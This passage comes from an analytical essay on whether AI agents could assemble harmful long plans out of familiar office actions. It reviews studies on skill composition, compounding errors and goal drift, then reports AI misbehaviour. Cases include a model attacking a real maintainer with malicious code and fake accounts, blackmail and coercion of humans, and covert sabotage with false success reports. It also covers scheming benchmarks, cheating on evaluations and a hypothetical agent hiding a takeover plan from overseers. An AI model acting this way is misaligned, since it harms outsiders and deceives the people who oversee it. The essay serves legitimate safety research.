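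The copy that had practised single operations improved on them but gained little on chains. The copy that had practised chains got much better at chains, and on single operations it did about as well as the other copy, or better than the original model. Two other open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern at level II.

At level III, the model had to split a list repeatedly into halves, summarise each half and merge the summaries. Every version of the model was nearly perfect at these operations separately, so a lack of basic skill cannot explain the failures on the whole task. Practice on whole tasks helped substantially, but accuracy still fell sharply as the lists got longer.

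He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with an upper limit on how often a chain fails:

P(the chain fails) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the average error rate on single operations, weighted by how often each case (an operation together with its input) comes up in training. C measures how well the training cases cover the ones that arise in chains. For each case, we divide the number of times a correct chain is expected to visit it by its share of the training examples, and C is the largest of these ratios.

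If training covers cases in exactly the proportions that chains need, C equals the number of operations in the chain. With a 1% error rate and 20 operations, the formula then guarantees only that at most 20% of chains fail. Errors compound because a chain gives the model many chances to make a mistake, and one early mistake can make every later step wrong.

C can be much larger if chains depend on cases that are rare in training, which He and colleagues call coverage shift. Suppose every chain includes a case that makes up one in 1,000 training examples, and the model always gets that case wrong but everything else right. Its error rate on single operations is only 0.1%, yet every chain fails. Something similar could happen to an office agent that has practised writing access requests from clear instructions. In a real project, it might have to write the request from its own untidy notes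 on an earlier job, an input that is rare in the practice tasks.

Branching tasks also require the model to decide which of several ready operations to do next. Single-operation exercises never include that decision, so even a perfect score on them would guarantee nothing about the model's choices.

Transfer from chains to single operations is easier because every chain starts with a single operation. If a mistake in that first operation makes the final answer wrong, a model that gets 95% of chains right must get at least 95% of the first operations right.

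The formula gives a worst case, so it explains why transfer can fail but does not predict that it will. A capable model might handle rare cases well by generalising from common ones. The proof also assumes that a model performs an operation as reliably within a longer task as in isolation. If longer tasks are distracting, transfer could be worse than the formula's worst case.

Practice on chains carried over well when the researchers changed the shape of the search trees or the density of the graphs the model built. But it brought only modest gains on tasks that needed a new skill, or when the researchers presented the same kind of problem as a story about patients booking appointments. In the story version, the model had to recognise that a familiar procedure applied, much as it would in office work.

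He and colleagues also ran a small pilot with tool calls, in which a model turns a user's request into software commands. One copy of the model practised on 300 requests that each needed one call, and another on 300 that each needed several. The first copy did not do well on requests that needed several calls, while the second did well on both kinds. This task is closer to what commercial agents do, but no call in the pilot needed the result of an earlier one. A request might, for example, involve looking up the weather in several cities. The first copy may partly have learned to stop after one call, which would be a much simpler failure than being unable to coordinate several.

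### When the model has to choose the steps

In most of these experiments, the model did not have to plan. The prompts for the string and list tasks give the operations in order, and a linked mathematics problem specifies how each part depends on the one before. An agent with a harmful plan would have to choose and order the steps itself.

The number puzzle Countdown tests some of that ability. The player has to reach a target number using each of a few given numbers once, and has to work out which operations to use and how to group them. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers.

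To test new combinations, the researchers removed every training puzzle built on the form A/B + C, along with its four-number extensions. Before training, the models could write expressions of this form but very rarely used them in puzzles that needed them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to produce the missing forms without training on any such puzzles, starting with the three-number version. It had practised division and addition in other arrangements and could combine them in this one.

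The models also solved some larger puzzles. With 32 attempts at each puzzle, the smallest model solved 68% of five-number puzzles at least once, and the largest solved 75%. With six numbers, they solved 41% and 45%.

The arrangement of the operations affected how hard a puzzle was. Park and colleagues found that when the smallest model divided an expression using two of the four numbers by an expression using the other two, it was right 88% of the time. When it divided a single number by an expression using the other three, as in A/(B − C/D), it was right only 61% of the time. The researchers attribute this to difficulty looking ahead, since the model has to commit to the division before it writes the part that makes the division useful. The gap was smaller for the largest model, at 91% and 80%.

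The researchers found a hint of the same problem in formal mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter model that writes computer-checked proofs favoured proofs with two balanced parts. Proofs with the heavier part at the end made up 35% of the examples it had learned to imitate, but 29% of its own proofs of the same statements after reinforcement learning. They had no copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning, so they could not show that this stage caused the change.

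The purchasing agent's plan also depends on looking ahead. The agent has reason to write a memo about small orders as a step toward control only if it has some idea of what it will later buy without a signature. But an office plan requires less foresight than a Countdown expression, because the agent sees the result of each step and can change the remaining ones. It could write the memo with only a rough idea of its next move.

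### Which plans a model could put together

The evidence that models can combine familiar skills is strongest for plans that pass the result of one familiar job to the next. Many links in the purchasing plan work this way. An approval leads to an order, the order needs a connection between two software systems, and a mismatch between their records leads to an access request. These links are common in honest work, so an agent that has learned to do that work has probably practised both the links and the separate jobs.

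A model that had practised only single office jobs might still be unable to assemble the plan. But published agent training already includes long tasks that link several services. He et al. recommend that developers favour such tasks over isolated drills, because the long tasks teach both the skills and how to combine them. Outsiders cannot check which combinations the leading laboratories' models have practised. Ni et al.'s result suggests that even a small share of combined tasks might be enough, although their two operations are far simpler than anything in an office.

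The models in these studies are also much weaker than the best current systems. Most have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the researchers often trained them on a single kind of puzzle for at most a few hundred steps. A leading model might succeed where these models failed, so their successes are better evidence about its abilities than their failures are.

The evidence is weaker for plans that require a new strategy. An agent whose spending limit has just gone up might find it useful to shorten its monthly reports, but nothing in the job of writing reports suggests this. The agent has to consider spending and reporting together and notice what they make possible, just as the solver of the polynomial problem has to notice that a familiar idea applies somewhere new. The small models were bad at this. But the connection between spending and reporting is much easier to see than a new mathematical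 proof, and a leading model would probably not have to invent it because many published accounts of fraud describe it.

Developers could make such plans harder for models to assemble by training them only on isolated tasks. But the models would also be worse at the sort of work customers want agents to do, such as handling a purchase from the first quotation to the final payment.

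## Can a model keep a long chain of steps on course?

A model that can join familiar jobs together may still make a mistake partway through. The purchasing plan takes hundreds of actions, and if any bad mistake would ruin it, the agent has to complete them all without making one. A defender of the competence version can therefore accept that every step is familiar and still predict that the plan will fail, because the chance of a bad mistake grows with the number of actions.

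### How small errors add up

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p. The chance that t steps in a row all succeed is

P(chain succeeds) = p × p × … × p = p^t

To find the length at which this falls to one half, set p^t equal to 1/2 and take logarithms. That gives t × ln p = −ln 2, so

t = ln 2 / (−ln p)

| Chance that a step succeeds | Steps at which the chain has an even chance | Chance of completing 400 steps |
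|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 67% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 96% |

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper on convex hulls and extrapolation, used this reasoning against language models in a 2023 talk, counting each token as a step. If one token in 1,000 were an error the model couldn't recover from, an answer of several thousand tokens would almost certainly go wrong.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more optimistic lesson from the same formula. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of the chain a model can manage. Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the chain ten times as long, even though the improvement looks tiny on a test of single steps.

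The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the agent never corrects one. Neither assumption is realistic. If the agent repaired nine out of ten of its errors, a step accuracy of 99% would be equivalent to 99.9%, and the even-chance length would rise from 69 steps to 693. But errors can also become more frequent as the chain goes on. If the error rate started at 0.1% and rose by 0.001 percentage points with each step, the even-chance length would fall from 693 steps to about 285. We need experiments to find out which effect is larger.

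### A long sum

Sinha and colleagues built a test that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives common five-letter words values between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its value and adds it to a running total. If "apple" has a value of 12 and "river" a value of −40, the total goes from 0 to 12 to −28.

The first test covered seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per step to produce that result. Since the model was almost perfect on the first step, its error rate must have risen as it went along.

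This could have happened because the history was getting longer, or because the model was reacting to its own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers wrote artificial histories with a controlled share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, small models still did somewhat worse than at the start, while open models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But the more errors the researchers put in, the worse the models did, including the largest.

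Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It makes sense for a network trained to predict text, because a page full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong one.

Models trained to reason before they answer did not have this problem. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had rewarded them for getting tasks right. Another is that they worked out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the record. Deleting old turns also helped the ordinary models, but telling them to check their answers only partly worked.

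The researchers also gave models many words in a single turn and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of V3, handled more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result implies an accuracy of about 99.99% per step.

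GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since. The sum is also much easier than office work, because every step is the same and the order of the additions does not matter. However, Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including one where the agent shops on a simulated website.

### Mistakes that lead somewhere unfamiliar

Researchers who train robots and cars by imitation had met a similar problem long before. Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. The driver never leaves the lane, so the recordings never show how to get back into it. A small error takes the car slightly off course, where the network has fewer examples and is more likely to make another error. In the insulin and traffic simulators, training itself caused the policy to drift, but this network drifts even though it was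 trained to copy the driver.

Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let ε be the chance that the imitator errs at a step, in the situations that the expert visits. Let T be the number of steps, and let each bad step cost 1. In the worst case, the first error spoils every step that follows. There are T chances to make that error, and it can cost at most T, so

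extra cost ≤ T × ε × T = εT²

With an error rate of one in 10,000, the limit is 1 bad step for a run of 100 steps, but 100 bad steps for a run ten times as long.

Later work found ways to avoid growth with the square of T. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, let the imitator act, asked the expert what to do in the situations it reached, and added the expert's answers to the training data. If the expert could recover from any single error with only a limited loss in performance, the gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's grew only in proportion to T.

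Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can avoid error that grows with the square of the number of steps if it uses the logarithmic loss, which language models also minimise when they learn to predict text. Added up over a run, this loss measures how far the imitator's whole runs depart from the expert's, and the guarantees rely on closeness over whole runs. Longer runs do not require more demonstrations if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, one learned rule covers every step, and the total score for a run has a fixed range. But the demonstrations have to be complete runs, and while people have left plenty of records of a year's honest bookkeeping, there are hardly any of an AI system taking over a company.

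Reinforcement learning is another possible solution, because an agent that practises on its own has to deal with the situations its mistakes create.

The familiar-steps argument is still vulnerable here, because the later steps of a plan may be familiar only if the earlier ones went well. An agent's own mistakes can put it in an unfamiliar situation, even without outside interference. Suppose the purchasing agent records an order that it never placed. At the end of the month, the accounts list goods that nobody can find, the supplier knows nothing about them, and the agent has to explain this to an auditor.

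Muddles like this are common in offices, so training plausibly covers them when they occur one at a time. It probably contains far fewer cases in which several have built up, each caused by an attempt to fix or hide the one before.

### Tasks that take people days

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of how long a task can be before a model fails to finish it. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve showing how each model's success rate changes with the time people need for a task. The model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that models usually finish them several times faster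 than people do.

Two of the estimates below come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher. The latest comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the technology publication The Information.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
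| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | Faisal |

METR released the last estimate in November 2026 and used a larger set of tasks for it, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. According to Faisal, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, while Sinha and colleagues cite the seven-month doubling time from METR's original study.

The exact time horizons are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the old task set contained few tasks that were long enough. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that systematic errors in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Cheating also makes horizons harder to estimate. METR (2026) detected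 more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

METR's data also show that accumulating slips poorly explain why models fail. METR usually runs a model six times on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been an independent coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. So most failures came from something in the particular task that the model could not do.

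In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found another pattern that the formula would not predict. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than those that take 2 minutes. Difficulty rose with length outside that range.

This partly supports the familiar-steps argument. If long tasks mostly fail at a few hard steps, an agent that can choose its own route may be able to avoid them. The purchasing agent does not need to persuade the most suspicious administrator if another department keeps a copy of the same records. But when a hard step can't be avoided, trying again will not help.

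### Half a million lines and 15,000 pages

AI agents have completed projects far longer than any task in METR's original set. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The original was about 535,000 lines long. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom Math reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages, and the agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

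A project like this succeeds because people or agents find and fix the mistakes. Even if 99.9% of the lines in a 535,000-line program were right the first time, more than 500 would be wrong. A compiler rejects many kinds of faulty code within seconds, and engineers can run the old and new programs and compare the results. In a formal proof, software checks every inference. An agent can also return to an earlier version of the file as often as necessary.

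These projects show that AI systems can keep a very long chain of work on course. But people directed them, and nobody had to hide the goals, so the projects are weaker evidence about an agent that has to direct itself.

### Losing sight of the goal

An agent can do each step correctly and still stray from its goal. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers about long tasks, lists three typical failures: the agent forgets an earlier decision, declares a half-finished job done, or gradually drifts from its goal. It adds that the length of task an agent can complete is often limited more by the software around the model than by the model itself.

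Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs tested this with a simulated vending machine in *Vending-Bench* (2025). The model had to order stock, set prices, collect the takings and pay a fee of $2 a day. Each task is easy, but a run could exceed 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, and on average it earned more than the one person who tried the task. Yet every model failed in some runs, often after a trivial error such as acting as though a delivery had arrived when it had not. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. The failures did not coincide with the model's memory filling up, so a shortage of memory probably did not cause them.

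Newer models are much steadier. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into an average of about $5,500 over a simulated year.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested whether agents keep to their goal. The agents traded shares in a simulation and were told to pursue one goal while their circumstances pushed them towards another. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its instructions for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns already in the record, which resembles self-conditioning. Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that newer models mostly resisted the same pressure, but many still drifted when the record began with the actions of a weaker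 agent that had already drifted.

All these goals came from instructions, and an agent can lose track of an instruction as its record grows. A goal acquired in training would be stored in the network and present at the start of every run, but the details of a plan would not be. The purchasing agent would start each run with only the details in its notes from earlier runs, which people can read. If it left its real plan out of the notes, it would have to work the plan out again each time.

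That may be less of a handicap than it sounds, because changes already made at the company would preserve some of the plan. Once the spending limit has gone up, every later run finds the higher limit and can consider how to use it. But such an agent could easily repeat an earlier run's request or contradict the reason given for it.

### When the checks are slow and people push back

Progress has been fastest where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a recent speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR included some harder-to-verify work in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff found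 none of the designs useful. The models are improving at this, however. METR rated the newest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Company figures show a similar gap. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company published success rates on its employees' real tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They did well at checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models, even though they could test the code.

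Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these figures with forecasts based on METR's chart. For an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as the one Google measured. Naam's critics have pointed out that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office and found that none met the standard Epoch AI has for its own employees.

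The purchasing plan mixes both kinds of work. The agent can find out in seconds whether its code runs, and within days whether an order has arrived. An answer to its memo may take longer, and a refusal may not reveal the real objection. The agent also cannot try a different memo on the finance director as if the first had never been sent.

Unlike compilers, people also remember failed attempts. A program that fails its tests 50 times is no harder to fix on the 51st attempt, but an administrator who has turned down three odd requests will look more closely at the fourth. This means an agent can't correct some errors. If each action carried a 0.1% chance of making someone suspicious enough to stop the agent, it would have about a 50% chance of getting through 693 actions, however good it was at correcting its other mistakes.

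Nobody knows the real figure, and it probably varies widely between companies. Most errors in the purchasing plan would be, and would look like, ordinary errors. If the link between the ordering and payment software broke, the company's engineers would help fix it. The agent would get this help with each job as long as people believed it was doing only that job.

The chain length at which a model has an even chance of success is also the wrong standard for a catastrophe. A company would not use an agent that ruined half of its projects, but a harmful plan that worked once in 100 attempts could still be a disaster if thousands of copies of the model tried it. At 99.9% reliability per step, a chain of 4,600 steps succeeds about once in 100 attempts. People would see the other 99 attempts fail, though, and the danger would then depend on whether anyone recognised the failures as attempts at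 the same thing.

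## Have AI agents done harm through ordinary actions?

There are no reports of an AI agent carrying out anything like the purchasing plan. The closest cases are a few incidents in which agents acted against real people or systems, and staged tests in which researchers gave a model a reason to do harm. How strongly these cases support the familiar-steps argument depends on whether every action was familiar, whether the agent chose the actions as parts of a plan, and where its aim came from.

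### An attack on a stranger

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what the most capable models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, among other models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic's public models have. Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet.

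In nine of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and investigated, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Including the other models, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, according to the technical report that Willison quotes. The attempts failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

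The attack used familiar kinds of actions, since programmers propose code changes, open accounts and comment on each other's projects every day. Malicious code was probably familiar to the model too, because security exercises contain a lot of it. But the individual steps were not innocent. A maintainer who read the code closely could have rejected it, and the fake accounts were dishonest in themselves. In this way the attack is closer to Madoff's backdated trades than to the purchasing plan.

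The steps clearly formed a plan, since the fake accounts were useful only for getting the code accepted, and the code only for reaching the flag. AISI had set the goal of capturing the flag, but the model itself decided to go through a stranger.

### Would it have stopped if it had known?

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas" and reasoned that they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would stop the attack, as it should if this was an honest mistake.

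The researchers summarized Mythos 5's record up to the point just before it submitted the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 statements suggesting, or stating outright, that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. The model continued for up to 50 turns while a simulator generated the tool responses, so nothing it did reached anyone. They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

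Adding statements to the summary did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 in place. But when the researchers stopped it at the same point and asked, with about four statements in the summary, it correctly answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test.

A flat prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. They are rightly concerned about those three runs, but the other 22 show that an order usually changed the model's conduct when evidence of harm had not.

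The researchers also asked Mythos 5 and other models whether the maintainer was real, and found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in their answers. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the 2026 date as a sign of a simulation. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. Less capable Claude models made such arguments less often, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

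Other models showed the same gap between judgement and action. In the main comparison, six of the seven models often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear gaps in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

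### Newer models

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers wrote 100 simulated security challenges. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts and offered the chance to attack an outsider. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason it wrote down when it did not try.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
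|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is not very reassuring, since it mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult. The latest Claude models' low rates look better, but those models suspected an alignment test (a test of whether they act as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test. Even if the results are taken at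 face value, Opus 5.5 could have a true attack rate of about 1% in such scenarios and still make no attacks in 300 runs.

GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have behaved differently on the real internet. Its attacks broke the rules of the challenge either way.

### Other incidents

Four other security tests reached real targets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Because they were acting on false information as well as an assigned aim, these cases reveal less about their judgement than the AISI replays do. Anthropic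 then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work, and found no further incident as serious. But most of those runs gave the model no opportunity of this kind, and a first scan for signs of internet access picked out only 9.2 million for closer review.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known incident that happened outside any test. A human maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published an article attacking him personally, to coerce him into reversing the decision. Writing an article is among the most familiar actions for a language model, and here it was a step in a plan to get the code accepted. The plan was very short, however, and its goal probably came from whatever work the agent's owner had set it.

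### Blackmail and bookkeeping

Staged tests let researchers repeat a situation many times and vary one thing at a time. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model managed the email of a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the best-known scenario, the model was instructed to serve American interests. Emails in the mailbox then showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that day, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

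Reading and sending email are familiar actions, though a threat is hardly a routine message. The models did choose the email for its effect, but their whole plan consisted of noticing a secret and using it. The researchers had supplied the goal and written the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way out. A threat of replacement was enough to produce blackmail even without a conflict over goals, but the models behaved well when the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict. The researchers also report that the models preferred ethical methods when any were available.

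Anthropic has since greatly reduced misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests, and the follow-up by Lynch and colleagues looked for different failures. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a fictional founder who is closing his company. It emails 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer has not approved. When an investor questions the amount, it drafts a friendly reply that leaves out a $35,000 payment to the founder, then deletes the payment's line from a spreadsheet. It refuses only when the founder asks it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting.

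Of the published tests, this scenario looks most like the purchasing plan, since it consists of emails and a tidied spreadsheet. But the plan was the founder's, and the model carried out his requests one at a time. Like the work of Madoff's clerks, the scenario illustrates how much harm a chain of office tasks can do. It does not show that a model would devise such a chain.

In a second scenario, the model did devise the method. Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent at an AI company, where colleagues had overruled its objections to an experiment. It secretly replaced one of the experiment's files so that the procedure would have no effect, then reported that the run had completed successfully. It interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs, while most other models that interfered told the team. Editing a file and writing a status report are everyday work for such an agent. But the message history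 it read at the start already contained the objections, so the scenario had at least suggested the aim. Gemini also noted in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues warn that they deliberately searched for scenarios that produced failures, so the rates are rough estimates of how often a failure recurs in a chosen setting and are weak evidence about ordinary use.

### What makes a model choose harm

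In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (November 2026), Jaipersaud and Creager separated the goal from the harm needed to protect it. They wrote twelve goals, three each about the model's own continued operation, an organisation's objectives, one person's welfare and many people's welfare. These ranged from finishing a weekly status report on time to preventing 100 deaths. The researchers added two goals from earlier safety tests.

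They paired the 14 goals with six kinds of harm: leaking information, deception, impersonation, sabotage, coercion and withholding help. Each kind had three degrees of severity, so there were 18 harms and 252 conflicts between a goal and a harm. In every conflict, the model could keep its goal only by doing the harm.

They tested one fairly old open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. When it had to pick an option with a single word, it was more likely to choose the harmful option if it rated the goal as more important, and less likely if it rated the harm as more severe. These two effects added together explained more than half of the variation in its choices between conflicts.

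The researchers then placed 94 of the conflicts in a simulated mailbox and varied how much the model had to find out for itself. Each version had 1,880 runs.

| What the model had in front of it at the start | Runs ending in the harmful action |
|---|---|
| The facts, and a statement that only the harmful action would save the goal | 45.3% |
| The facts alone | 25.4% |
| A mailbox to search for the facts | 2.8% |

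The last figure looks like restraint, but in 84% of those runs the model neither did the harm nor refused. Jaipersaud and Creager separate the two explanations with an identity:

P(harmful action) = P(the run reaches a decision) × P(the decision is harmful, if there is one)

The first factor is 0.16, so an overall rate of 2.8% means that about one decision in six was harmful. The overall rate was low largely because the model failed to work out what was going on, as the competence version of the novelty objection would predict. A more capable model would reach a decision more often, and would therefore do harm more often unless it also refused more often.

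In another test, the researchers inserted a one-word choice into the Qwen model's record, then asked it to act. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after a harmful choice and about 3% of the time after a refusal. Mythos 5, by contrast, condemned the attack when asked about it but carried on when not asked. The results may differ because the Qwen model's choice was still in its record when it acted, whereas AISI asked its questions separately from the runs in which the attack continued. The two studies differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

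### A hidden second job

The tests described so far put the model under pressure or gave it a conflicting goal. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested which of these factors matters most. They built 400 scenarios, each with a harmless task that the agent could finish honestly, and ran five older models in them with simulated tools. They counted a run as scheming if the agent covertly pursued a goal of its own beyond the task.

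They counted scheming in 22% to 32% of runs, depending on the model, when the instructions contained no long-term goal, pressure or hints. Pressure, such as a threat to end the agent's contract, added 2 to 8.5 percentage points. An explicit long-term goal raised the rate to between 74% and 81% in the four models for which they give figures. One such goal, for an agent auditing a bank's security, was to gain lasting access and make the bank dependent on it. The purchasing agent achieves almost exactly this by step 8. The most common covert method was also similar to the purchasing agent's approach. The agent produced a visible version that did what the user wanted and a hidden one that served its other goal.

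The scheming rates for models given no goal are the most relevant to the familiar-steps argument, but also the least reliable. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it when given a goal and a hint, so the 400 scenarios over-represent tempting ones. They also used another AI model to judge which runs counted as scheming. Compared with human annotators, the judge had an accuracy and a precision (the share of flagged runs that people also called scheming) of 83.03%, and it missed no scheming. Those figures can all be true only if it flagged every run in the sample, including the 17% that people had cleared. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that the judge can recognise runs without scheming, and the lowest rates depend on that ability.

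The scenarios are also short. Ruan and colleagues leave to future work whether agents would accumulate resources, build trust or delay misbehaviour, and the purchasing plan depends on all three.

### Were the situations themselves unusual?

Much of this evidence is compatible with the novelty objection. In the blackmail scenario, a model learns almost at once that an executive is about to replace it, that he has a guilty secret and that nobody who could overrule him is available. This combination is far more common in thrillers than in real offices. An objector can accept that the email was a familiar kind of action and still point out that the local situation was unfamiliar. The second premise of the familiar-steps argument requires both to be familiar. On this reading, the tests show that models behave badly when given contrived input, which is compatible with the coverage version.

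The way researchers build their scenarios strengthens this reply. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, for example, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that most of the ten models they tested misbehaved in more than 65% of simulated dilemmas. But an AI system had rewritten each dilemma until it was sharp enough, and half of the available actions were harmful by design. Such a test can show how a model behaves under strain, but not how often that strain would arise.

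When Anthropic asked Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test, Claude misbehaved more in the runs where it concluded that the situation was real. This counts against the idea that models were simply playing along with a story.

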